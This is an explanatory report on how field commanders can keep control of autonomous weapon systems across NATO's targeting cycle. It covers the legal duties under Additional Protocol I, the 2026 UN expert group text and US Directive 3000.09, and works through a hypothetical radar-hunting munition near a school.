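# How field commanders can keep control of autonomous weapon systems across the targeting cycle

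## Autonomous weapons and the targeting cycle

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, can identify, select and strike targets without further human action. The officer who orders its use chooses a kind of target, an area and a length of time, and the weapon's sensors and software select the individual targets within those limits. Since 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves. Better sensors and artificial intelligence are now beginning to extend the use of autonomous weapons to more kinds of target, and to places where civilians live.

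Armed forces choose what to strike through the targeting cycle, a repeated process of setting objectives, choosing targets and means, striking, and assessing the result. Most of the people who take part in it do not fire weapons themselves. When the weapon is autonomous, a field commander's control depends on what people decide at each phase and how much of those decisions they can still change after launch.

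### Two definitions

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select targets and engage them, meaning apply force to them, with no "further intervention by an operator". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites this definition and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

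The United Nations definition took much longer. States began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and in 2017 they moved the discussions to a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In February 2025, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2025), there was still no universally accepted definition. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) containing a text that nearly 130 countries had agreed, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and the technology that works with it, which together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect and without intervention by a human operator. The paragraph is not yet law. In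 November 2026 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, an outcome that The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) described as well short of the binding ban that many had sought.

The two definitions only partly overlap. The American one does not require anyone to die. The UN one depends on what a system is capable of, which Sari thinks widens it considerably, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. In a network, one sensor may spot an object, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and a third element may fire. These elements can change from one strike to the next, so it is hard to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

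An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), stated explicitly that a weapon system can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Someone always sets those parameters, so the classification depends on whether a person or the system selects the individual object.

### One radar, three ways to strike it

When a remotely piloted drone is used to attack an enemy air-defence radar hidden somewhere in a valley, a distant crew watches the video, finds the radar, decides that it is the right target and releases a missile. Although no one is aboard the aircraft, a person chooses the specific radar to attack and when to attack it.

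A decision support system is software that gives people information or recommendations about targets but does not itself apply force. Here it would sort through imagery and intercepted signals and mark a spot on the map as a probable radar. An analyst checks the mark, a commander approves the strike, and an aircraft or a gun carries it out.

A commander using an autonomous weapon system might send a munition to circle over a valley for two hours, looking for radars. The munition carries a target profile, the set of sensor signatures it treats as a target, and dives when a signal matches the profile. The strike can happen without anyone on the commander's side having looked at the target beforehand. They may not know until afterwards which radar the munition hit, or whether it hit a radar at all.

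*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares how errors in the two kinds of system lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it strikes unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Preventing harm from the weapon therefore depends on limits on target types, area and duration, and on some means of intervening, while preventing harm from the software depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

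Decision support is already widespread. The US Project Maven detects, classifies and tracks objects in drone video and satellite imagery. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address. Israeli forces also "bank" targets before a conflict, using databases to track and update thousands of them, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026).

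A single machine can be either kind of system, depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it without waiting for the operator. Read literally, a definition based on capability would seem to cover the Patriot in both modes, but the mode is what matters to the officer in charge.

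### What the human still decides

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states adopted, defends a ship against missiles and aircraft at close range. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it destroyed the target, with no operator input. The crew decides when to switch it on and off. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives reasons why people have been able to keep older defensive systems like this under control. The user is on the spot, understands the surroundings, and can adapt or deactivate the weapon when something changes. The target profile is fixed and simple, a projectile in the sky, so the operator has a fair idea of what might trigger the weapon. There are also few civilians in the path of an anti-ship missile.

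Those conditions weaken with a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it dives on a target. In many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. Others search on their own, such as the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions. People set the area, time and target profile for these weapons, but don't choose the specific object they hit. The user may be many kilometres away, and the situation on the ground can change during the flight.

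A drone that completes its final approach alone leaves more of the targeting to the operator. The operator finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it, and the software steers the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. This comes closest to what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the individual target. That label no longer fits if the drone loses the marked vehicle and locks on to a similar one nearby, because the software has then selected a target itself.

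### The six phases

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), still the alliance's current public edition, gives the fullest public account of the cycle and divides it into six phases. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) uses nearly the same names for the commander's decision and the execution of the mission. The Pentagon restricts access to its newer joint text, but some of the changes appear in Air Force doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm.

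Blanchard and Bruun condense the national versions of the targeting cycle into four phases, which are easier to remember. The table matches each of NATO's six phases to the closest of these four.

| NATO phase | Nearest SIPRI phase | What comes out | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and guidance | Goals | Targeting annex to the operation plan | Commander and planners |
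| 2. Target development | Targets and means | Lists of valid, restricted and protected objects | Intelligence staff, then operations staff and legal adviser |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Targets and means | Draft list in order of priority | Fires staff, who match weapons to targets |
| 4. Commander's decision and assignment of forces | Targets and means | Approved list, with tasks for each component | Commander |
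| 5. Mission planning and execution | Execution | Orders to units, then strikes | Unit commanders, their staffs and operators |
| 6. Assessment | Assessment | Findings for the next round | Intelligence and operations staff |

In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, on which the member governments sit, first approves target sets, which are broad groups such as an enemy's air defences. The joint force commander then states what the force is to achieve within these sets, under what circumstances and within which parameters. The resulting annex also names who holds the authority to approve strikes, which can be delegated down the chain of command if its terms allow. Commanders have to make the political guidance precise. Ekelhof (2018) observes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, that this guidance is often very broad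 and vague.

In the second phase, intelligence staff study the air defences as a system and work out which radars the system depends on most. They record what each radar is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. This can take many months. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting work.

Intelligence staff first check whether the information about the target is accurate. Operations staff then lead the validation, asking whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. They also ask whether the strike fits the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when, against whom and on whose authority it may use force. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, under the commander or a delegate, makes the formal decision. Hospitals and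 other protected objects go on a no-strike list. Valid targets that may be attacked only under certain conditions, such as at a set time of day or by a particular method, go on a restricted list.

Staff usually first consider an autonomous weapon system in phase 3, as one of several possible means. The fires staff work out which weapon would produce the effect the commander wants, and how many they would need. They also estimate the harm to civilians, and the legal adviser considers whether the force can lawfully engage the target with the means it has. This analysis usually starts from a known object at a known place. When a munition searches a valley for targets, the staff know neither, so they have to consider every spot where something might match its target profile.

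The commander then approves, rejects or suspends each target. NATO expects the staff to brief the commander on the choice of weapon, particularly when they cannot remove the risk to civilians. The approved list is a formal order to the force's land, sea, air and special operations components to engage the targets on it.

In phase 5, staffs at the lower, component level repeat much the same steps in finer detail and issue orders to units. Before a strike, the people carrying it out need positive identification, which NATO describes as reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective, judged by its function and location. Higher staffs monitor the execution and redirect forces when priorities change.

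Assessment after an attack covers the physical damage, whether the target still works, and how its loss affects the larger system. NATO wants a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties in this phase. Ekelhof cautions that in air campaigns such casualties may not be discovered until someone examines the site on the ground.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls targeting a command function that needs the commander's oversight and involvement. No single branch of the staff owns the process. Planners contribute their knowledge of the wider plan, operators their combat experience, intelligence staff their knowledge of the enemy, and military lawyers their reading of the law and the rules of engagement.

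### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

Execution has its own sequence inside phase 5, which American forces break into six steps. For the radar in the valley, they run as follows:

1. **Find:** a sensor picks up a signal that may come from a radar.
2. **Fix:** the crew or the staff establish what it is and exactly where it is.
3. **Track:** they keep a sensor on it, in case it moves.
4. **Target:** they choose a weapon, check the law, the rules of engagement and the danger to civilians, and obtain approval.
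5. **Engage:** the unit strikes.
6. **Assess:** someone looks at the result.

NATO adds a step, "exploit", before the assessment.

With a piloted aircraft or a remotely piloted drone, someone with authority approves the strike late in the cycle, when people already know which object they would be attacking. A munition that searches alone goes from finding a target to engaging it without a break, so the commander has to approve a category of target in a given area before any specific target has been found. The weapon then selects the specific target. Phalanx also does its own kill assessment.

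### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The six phases describe deliberate targeting, which means striking targets planned in advance. Some of these strikes are scheduled for a set time, while others are "on call", meaning that the force has planned the strike and waits for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that appear or are found during an operation, usually within the current 24 hours. Such a target may be on a list but not in that day's plan, partly developed, or completely unexpected. The checks are the same in principle, but staff apply them faster and less formally. According to American joint doctrine quoted by Sari, staff might not describe these targets in the same detail before the strike.

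Deliberate and dynamic targets differ in whether there was time to plan the strike. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with moving ones, since its planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets.

A searching munition falls on both sides of this division. The commander can plan the mission days ahead, using the usual targeting boards and target lists, but the individual radar the munition finds may be one that no staff officer knew about. On-call targeting is the closest familiar practice, but there the staff normally know what they are waiting for, and a person confirms that it has arrived.

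Self-defence falls outside both. NATO's procedures do not limit a force's right to defend itself against an attack that is under way or about to happen. Ekelhof therefore leaves Phalanx and Patriot out of her analysis, since their crews do not convene a target board when a missile is incoming. The autonomous weapons with the longest service record have thus worked largely outside the targeting cycle, so their record provides little evidence of how a commander would fare with one inside it.

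### Why the phases run together

Ekelhof reports that the phases, which follow one another on paper, in practice repeat, run backwards and sometimes happen at once. One reason is that a large force handles many targets at different stages. Another is that vehicles move and buildings change hands, so intelligence staff have to keep revising work on a target they finished weeks ago, and a new report can send an approved target back to phase 2. The planning in phase 5 also repeats the earlier phases on a smaller scale, and assessment can change the objectives set at the start.

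The boundaries between the phases of the targeting cycle are partly convention. Ekelhof, writing before the 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, placed the prioritised target list at the end of phase 2. NATO staff now draft the list in phase 3, and the commander approves it in phase 4.

This untidiness is useful because it gives people several chances to notice that something has changed, the last of them moments before the strike. Decision support systems can feed into nearly all of these rounds, but Blanchard and Bruun stress that an autonomous weapon system works only in execution.

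### Where the weapon comes in

Sari describes target selection as a series of filters that narrow the candidates, first by political approval, then by military priorities, the quality of the intelligence and the law. An autonomous weapon system applies only one filter, near the end, when it compares what its sensors detect with the target profile it carries. People have already applied the others to a category or an area, without seeing the object the weapon will eventually strike.

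With an ordinary weapon, the person firing it can catch problems that earlier checks missed, such as a radar that has moved into a school yard or a truck that matched the description yesterday but is carrying wounded today. An autonomous weapon system will register such a change only if its designers or the commander's staff anticipated it and the sensors can detect it. Otherwise, someone has to be watching, with the means and the time to stop the attack.

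Governments and lawyers disagree about whether decisions made in the early phases can amount to enough control. Commanders face a practical difficulty either way, because the weapon acts in phase 5, often within seconds, while the choices that limit it (which targets, where, for how long, on whose authority) are mostly made in phases 1 to 4 and in the orders written just before launch.

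## What law and policy require of the commander

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict governs their use by placing duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, including a commander who sends a munition to search a valley for radars. These duties are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, considers the Protocol's main rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds every state.

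### Duties before and during an attack

The rule of distinction allows a force to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence radar qualifies by its nature. A farmhouse qualifies by its use while soldiers fire from it, but normally not after they leave.

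Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded beforehand from the information available, whether the attack turned out well or badly.

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out specific duties under these rules. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. The force must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. It must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, where circumstances permit.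 States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible given all the circumstances, including military ones.

A searching weapon changes verification more than any other task. Staff don't know which radar the munition will find, so they can verify only whether the target profile fits enemy radars and little else, and whether anything in the valley over the next two hours could match it without being a lawful target. A state's legal review, done before the weapon enters service, can't settle this, because the answer depends on what is in the valley that day.

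The duty to cancel applies after launch, but only once a problem "becomes apparent", which presupposes that somebody is in a position to notice. On ratifying the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, nobody has the duty if nobody can recall the munition after launch. The commander's responsibility is then to decide before launch whether it is acceptable to use a weapon that nobody can stop, in that place and for that long.

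People can't carry out the duties in the Protocol's rules on attacks without some form of human control, though the rules don't use that term. The duties also give a standard for how much control is enough. Before launch, the commander must be able to make the legal judgments for everything the weapon might strike. After launch, either those judgments must stay valid until the weapon stops, or someone must be able to find out that they no longer hold and intervene.

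### When one launch leads to several strikes

All these duties apply to "an attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The definition doesn't settle where one attack ends and the next begins. This seldom matters with a rifle or a bomb, but when a group of munitions strikes several objects over two hours, the lawfulness of the order can depend on whether the strikes count as one attack or several.

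Suppose a commander releases six munitions over a valley with four radars. Three stand on bare ridges, and the fourth is beside a farmhouse where a family of five lives. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander weighs five expected deaths against the advantage of opening the valley to friendly aircraft, and might find that acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander has to weigh those deaths against the advantage of destroying the fourth radar alone. With the other three destroyed, aircraft might be able to fly around it, and five deaths could then be excessive.

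Several NATO members, including the United Kingdom and Germany, support the broad reading. On joining the Protocol, they declared that they would assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. They had in mind coordinated operations in which people would still make decisions along the way. The Protocol also limits how far an attacker can group targets together, since Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. The longer one "attack" lasts, the older its information becomes. A strike after 110 minutes rests on a judgment that someone made before launch.

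On the narrow reading, every engagement is an attack that someone has to decide on. Applied strictly, this could rule out any weapon that finds its own targets, since a commander can't decide to strike an object nobody knows about. A less strict version would let one decision cover several engagements, provided the commander's reasoning holds for each. Landmines raised a similar difficulty because they also explode at a time nobody chooses, against whoever or whatever sets them off. States dealt with mines through special rules on marking, recording and self-destruction, but they have not yet adopted special rules for autonomous weapons.

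An order is lawful on either reading if every strike the weapon could make within its limits would be lawful by itself, so a commander need not wait for lawyers to agree. In the example, the commander could meet this condition by excluding the farmhouse from the search area or requiring a person to approve any strike near it.

### What the expert group adopted

The UN expert group spent three years trying to put such ideas into a common text. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it during the talks. In 2025, according to SIPRI, delegates paid particular attention to the definition of the weapons and the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The UN's disarmament office lists further drafts from June, July and 3 September 2026 (UNODA, 2026). Delegates were still changing the wording on 4 September, the day they adopted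 the report.

The definition affects how a commander should write an order, because a weapon falls outside it when people choose the specific target or "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the adoption that this phrase covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. It does not cover a category within which the system picks its own targets. An order to strike the four radars that a drone crew filmed this morning therefore names a specific group, but an order to strike any radar of that type in the valley does not.

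The people concerned must also determine when the weapon strikes. A United Nations transcript shows that one delegation objected to this addition because it considered the choice of target to be the critical human judgment, regardless of when the strike occurs. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, nevertheless includes the condition in its summary of the adopted elements. Under this condition, a munition that waits above one known radar and dives at a time set by its own software would apparently still count as autonomous.

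The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final week the phrase had become "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment, which leaves room to argue that a machine could supply the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, it accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

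According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the adopted elements, states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and control. Responsibility for using the weapons can't pass to a machine. States should also place suitable limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and be able to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

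The table compares some of these points with the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By the September 2026 adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Kinds of target | Military objects only | Restriction removed by the July draft |
| Understanding the weapon | States ensure that commanders and operators understand its capabilities and limits | Its use and expected effects "can be understood" |
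| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Ability to stop or neutralise it where feasible |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures | Paragraph removed on 3 September |

The chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because of a dispute over one verb. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the subject for later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision. The deletion makes little difference to field commanders, who don't decide what the state buys or sells.

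The new wording on understanding matters more to the commander. The chair told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon can be understood. An engineer may understand a weapon well while the commander who orders its use does not, but Article 57 puts the duty to verify on the commander.

Some widely supported proposals were also dropped, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people can't predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC, in a working paper for the November conference, observed that the group had failed to agree on the content of any specific bans or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,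 a transcript of the preparatory meeting. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's report didn't reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The November 2026 Review Conference endorsed the elements and agreed on two more years of drafting, but Russia refused the word "negotiate", so the group's task is to "elaborate" an instrument (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). States postponed deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding until they have finished drafting it (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

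### The American standard

American policy uses the term "judgment", while the UN text refers to both judgment and control. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and comply with the rules of engagement, the weapon's safety rules, the law of war and any treaties that apply.

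The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the US delegation argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, approving its suggested strikes by reflex. But a commander who has thought hard about where and when to release a self-guiding munition exercises a good deal of judgment, even without steering it.

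That is a fair criticism of the idea that a person pressing a button is enough. But the American wording gives a commander little help in deciding whether the level of judgment in a particular attack was appropriate, and it doesn't require anyone to keep watching after launch. Much depends on training, the rules of engagement and the commander's own sense of what could go wrong.

The directive is department policy, not a statute, so a defence secretary can amend or cancel it without a vote in Congress, and a president can order the secretary to do so. Congress has used annual defence acts to impose reporting duties, which keep it informed but don't prevent changes to the directive. The 2024 act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

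The United States has argued against new binding international rules. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, described by 日本時事新聞, it recommended a non-binding document that states could apply at once and revise as technology and military practice change. It saw no demonstrated need for new legal limits and argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

### A radar in a schoolyard

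A specific attack makes the disagreement over these words easier to judge. A brigade commander sends one munition to spend two hours searching a valley for a particular type of air-defence radar. At dawn, a drone crew had photographed the valley and found no civilians near any spot where such a radar could stand. Seventy minutes after launch, an enemy crew tows a radar into a schoolyard, beside a building where thirty displaced people have just taken shelter. The munition recognises only radar signals. It would abort on a radio order, but the commander has sent the drone elsewhere and nobody is watching the valley.

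The radar is a lawful target, but whether a strike on it would be proportionate depends on the expected harm to civilians next door, which the munition cannot assess.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, locates human control in the whole targeting cycle. People set the objective, studied the enemy's radars, chose the munition, estimated the harm and approved the mission, so they exercised considerable control over the attack before launch. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise describes control as distributed among many people, and points out that a pilot who releases a guided bomb at coordinates supplied by others may know little about the target. If control required the person releasing the weapon to examine the target, much ordinary bombing would not qualify either.

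This describes military practice accurately, but it doesn't automatically excuse the commander. Any air-defence specialist on the staff would know that mobile radars move. Competent planners would have asked where the radars might go, then shortened the search, excluded the school or kept the drone overhead. The comparison with the pilot is limited, though, because someone chose and studied the object at the pilot's coordinates, while nobody chose the radar in the schoolyard.

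Because of that difference, Amoroso and Tamburrini find the distributed view too permissive. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they assign people three roles that careful planning can't fully replace. A person should be a fail-safe who can prevent a malfunction or mistake from causing an unlawful strike. A person should also be in a position to answer for the strike, and a moral agent should make the decisions that affect human life. They would require people to select or approve targets by default, but let states agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming projectiles.

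The brigade commander fails this test because the munition had no human fail-safe when it was needed. Applied generally, the test would require a person to approve every strike. Some enemy radars would then survive and shoot down aircraft, because a crew may switch its radar on for less than a minute and jamming may cut the link to the munition. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions could reduce this problem, but the debate would then be mostly about which exceptions states should allow. The case for an exception is much stronger for a munition that hunts radars in an empty desert than for one that hunts them near a school.

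*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) takes a more practical approach, dividing control into awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering means choosing and configuring the weapon for the task, and context control means limiting where and when it operates. In the brigade's case, the choice of weapon may have been sound, and the staff could predict well enough that it would attack a radar of the right type. Context control was poor because two hours is a long time in a place where a radar can move in minutes. Awareness was good at dawn but was lost by the seventieth minute.

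Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the Protocol's provision on legal review, made a related argument at the UN talks in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it called phrases such as "meaningful human control" an "overarching shorthand" that acquires substance only through specific obligations. This is persuasive, because staff officers can do more with a list of obligations than with the word "meaningful". But a list doesn't set a threshold for how much control is enough. Two officers could agree on every element of the schoolyard case and still disagree about whether excellent prediction makes up for weak awareness. They would have to return to Article 57 and ask whether the commander could still judge the harm to civilians.

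Another proposal is to speak of "command" instead of "control". A commander gives a platoon an order with limits, provides the means, supervises and answers for the result, but doesn't control each shot. On this view, commanders should treat an autonomous weapon the same way. The term suits the way armed forces think and draws attention to the order itself. In the schoolyard case, it raises the sensible questions of whether the limits were tight enough and who was assigned to supervise.

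But command over soldiers works partly because soldiers can think. A patrol leader who reached the schoolyard would see the families and would be personally bound by law not to carry out a plainly unlawful attack. The munition can't see the families and has no legal duties, so a commander who relies on "command" has to make up for this, either with limits that keep the weapon away from such places or with a person who watches and can call it off. Once the order provides for that, "command" and "control" differ mostly in wording.

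The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A military radar is unlikely to have become a civilian object, unlike a civilian bus that carried troops yesterday and might be carrying passengers today.

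These limits would remove some of the hardest cases, and commanders can apply them without waiting for a treaty. But they wouldn't save the people in the school, because the radar is the kind of object the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target. Protecting people near a lawful target requires limits on where and when the weapon operates, or a person who can intervene. The ICRC has also recommended these measures since 2021, including using autonomous weapons only in situations where no civilians are present.

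Some governments oppose reading the UN text as a duty of continuous supervision. Türkiye stated before the adoption, in the United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" over the weapon at every phase of its use. Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose its forms and methods, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. The American preference for "judgment" has much the same effect, since a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then let the weapon operate on its own.

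States have reasonable grounds for refusing to require constant control. Such a requirement would rule out Phalanx, a ship's gun that has to fire faster than its crew can decide, and would add little over an empty stretch of sea. The refusals also leave in place the adopted measures on limiting and stopping the weapon. A state that rejects constant control can still expect its officers to keep a munition on a short search, away from villages, with a working abort link.

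The American standard is more forgiving to the brigade commander than Article 57. The munition met the directive's technical requirement because it stayed within its two-hour limit and its assigned valley and attacked the right kind of radar. The commander could also cite the dawn photographs as evidence of judgment. Article 57, however, requires every feasible precaution. The commander had a drone, a working radio link and good reason to expect that a radar might move. Unless the drone's other task was more pressing, it was feasible to keep it over the valley, where the crew could have seen people entering the school and aborted the strike.

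## Before deployment: knowing the weapon and preparing the people

The brigade commander in the schoolyard case chose where the munition would search and for how long. Others had decided the rest years earlier, including which signals the munition would attack and what it would do if the radio link failed. A commander has to learn those choices before the unit takes the weapon into the field.

Most of this information comes from three official processes that Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish in *Winning by the Rules*. A legal review determines whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon. Testing establishes what it can and can't do. In the United States, senior officials also review whether the weapon meets the department's policy on autonomy.

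### What a legal review settles

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, as Wood and Hamilton note. The UK Government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) presents such reviews as a way to assure commanders, soldiers and others that British weapons are lawful.

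That assurance is narrower than it may sound. A favourable review of the radar-hunting munition means only that some lawful use for it exists, perhaps against radars in an empty desert. Using it in the valley may still be unlawful. The reviewing lawyers may also have attached conditions, such as a ban on use near civilian airports, which have radars too. States publish few of these reviews, so the unit's legal adviser should ask for the conditions and the uses the reviewers had in mind, which are more useful to the commander than the verdict.

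Lawyers can judge an expanding bullet largely from its design, but a weapon that recognises targets through machine learning is harder to judge because its behaviour depends on its training data. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a state can't fulfil Article 36 without examining how that data was chosen, since a weapon trained on unrepresentative data may misidentify targets systematically. Schipper (2025), in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, interviewed eleven operational, legal and technical specialists in the Netherlands and concluded that robust advance reviews of these weapons have limited feasibility. The sample is small and from one country, but governments are also still comparing review methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Australia convened a third expert meeting on the subject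 in March 2025, where officials voluntarily described their national practices.

### What testing settles

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests that allow for an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which appears only when the parts of a system interact.

The directive's glossary defines "failure" to include operator error, lost communications, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations, as well as broken parts. A test report that counts only malfunctions therefore omits much of what the directive treats as failure.

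The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that has passed its tests will still make mistakes, at a rate that someone judged acceptable for a particular mission. The commander has to find out both the rate and the mission, because a rate that is acceptable on the open sea may be too high beside a village.

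The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A draft defence act, which a Senate committee finished in June 2026, would put testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law and make that office responsible for applying them. The draft's prospects are uncertain. If Congress accepted both the cut and the draft, a smaller office would have to take on this added work, and commanders would have more reason to ask how many trials support a test result.

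### Senior approval in the United States

The directive requires two approvals for most new autonomous weapons, each from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before formal development, these officials check whether the plans meet the directive's standards on judgment, time and area, and whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

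Before the weapon enters service, reviewers check that it meets three requirements. Developers must have demonstrated that the weapon, its interface and its training allow appropriate human judgment. Testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. A monitoring scheme must also be in place to catch changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures.

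Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by incoming objects. The exemption depends on how the unit uses the weapon. If a base commander set an anti-drone gun to fire by itself on trucks passing along a nearby road, the gun would no longer be exempt. The directive makes combatant commanders, the senior officers who run the major American commands, responsible for preventing such a change of use without specific approval. They must also use each weapon in keeping with its testing, training and approval. A unit can't follow that rule unless it has the scope of the approval in writing.

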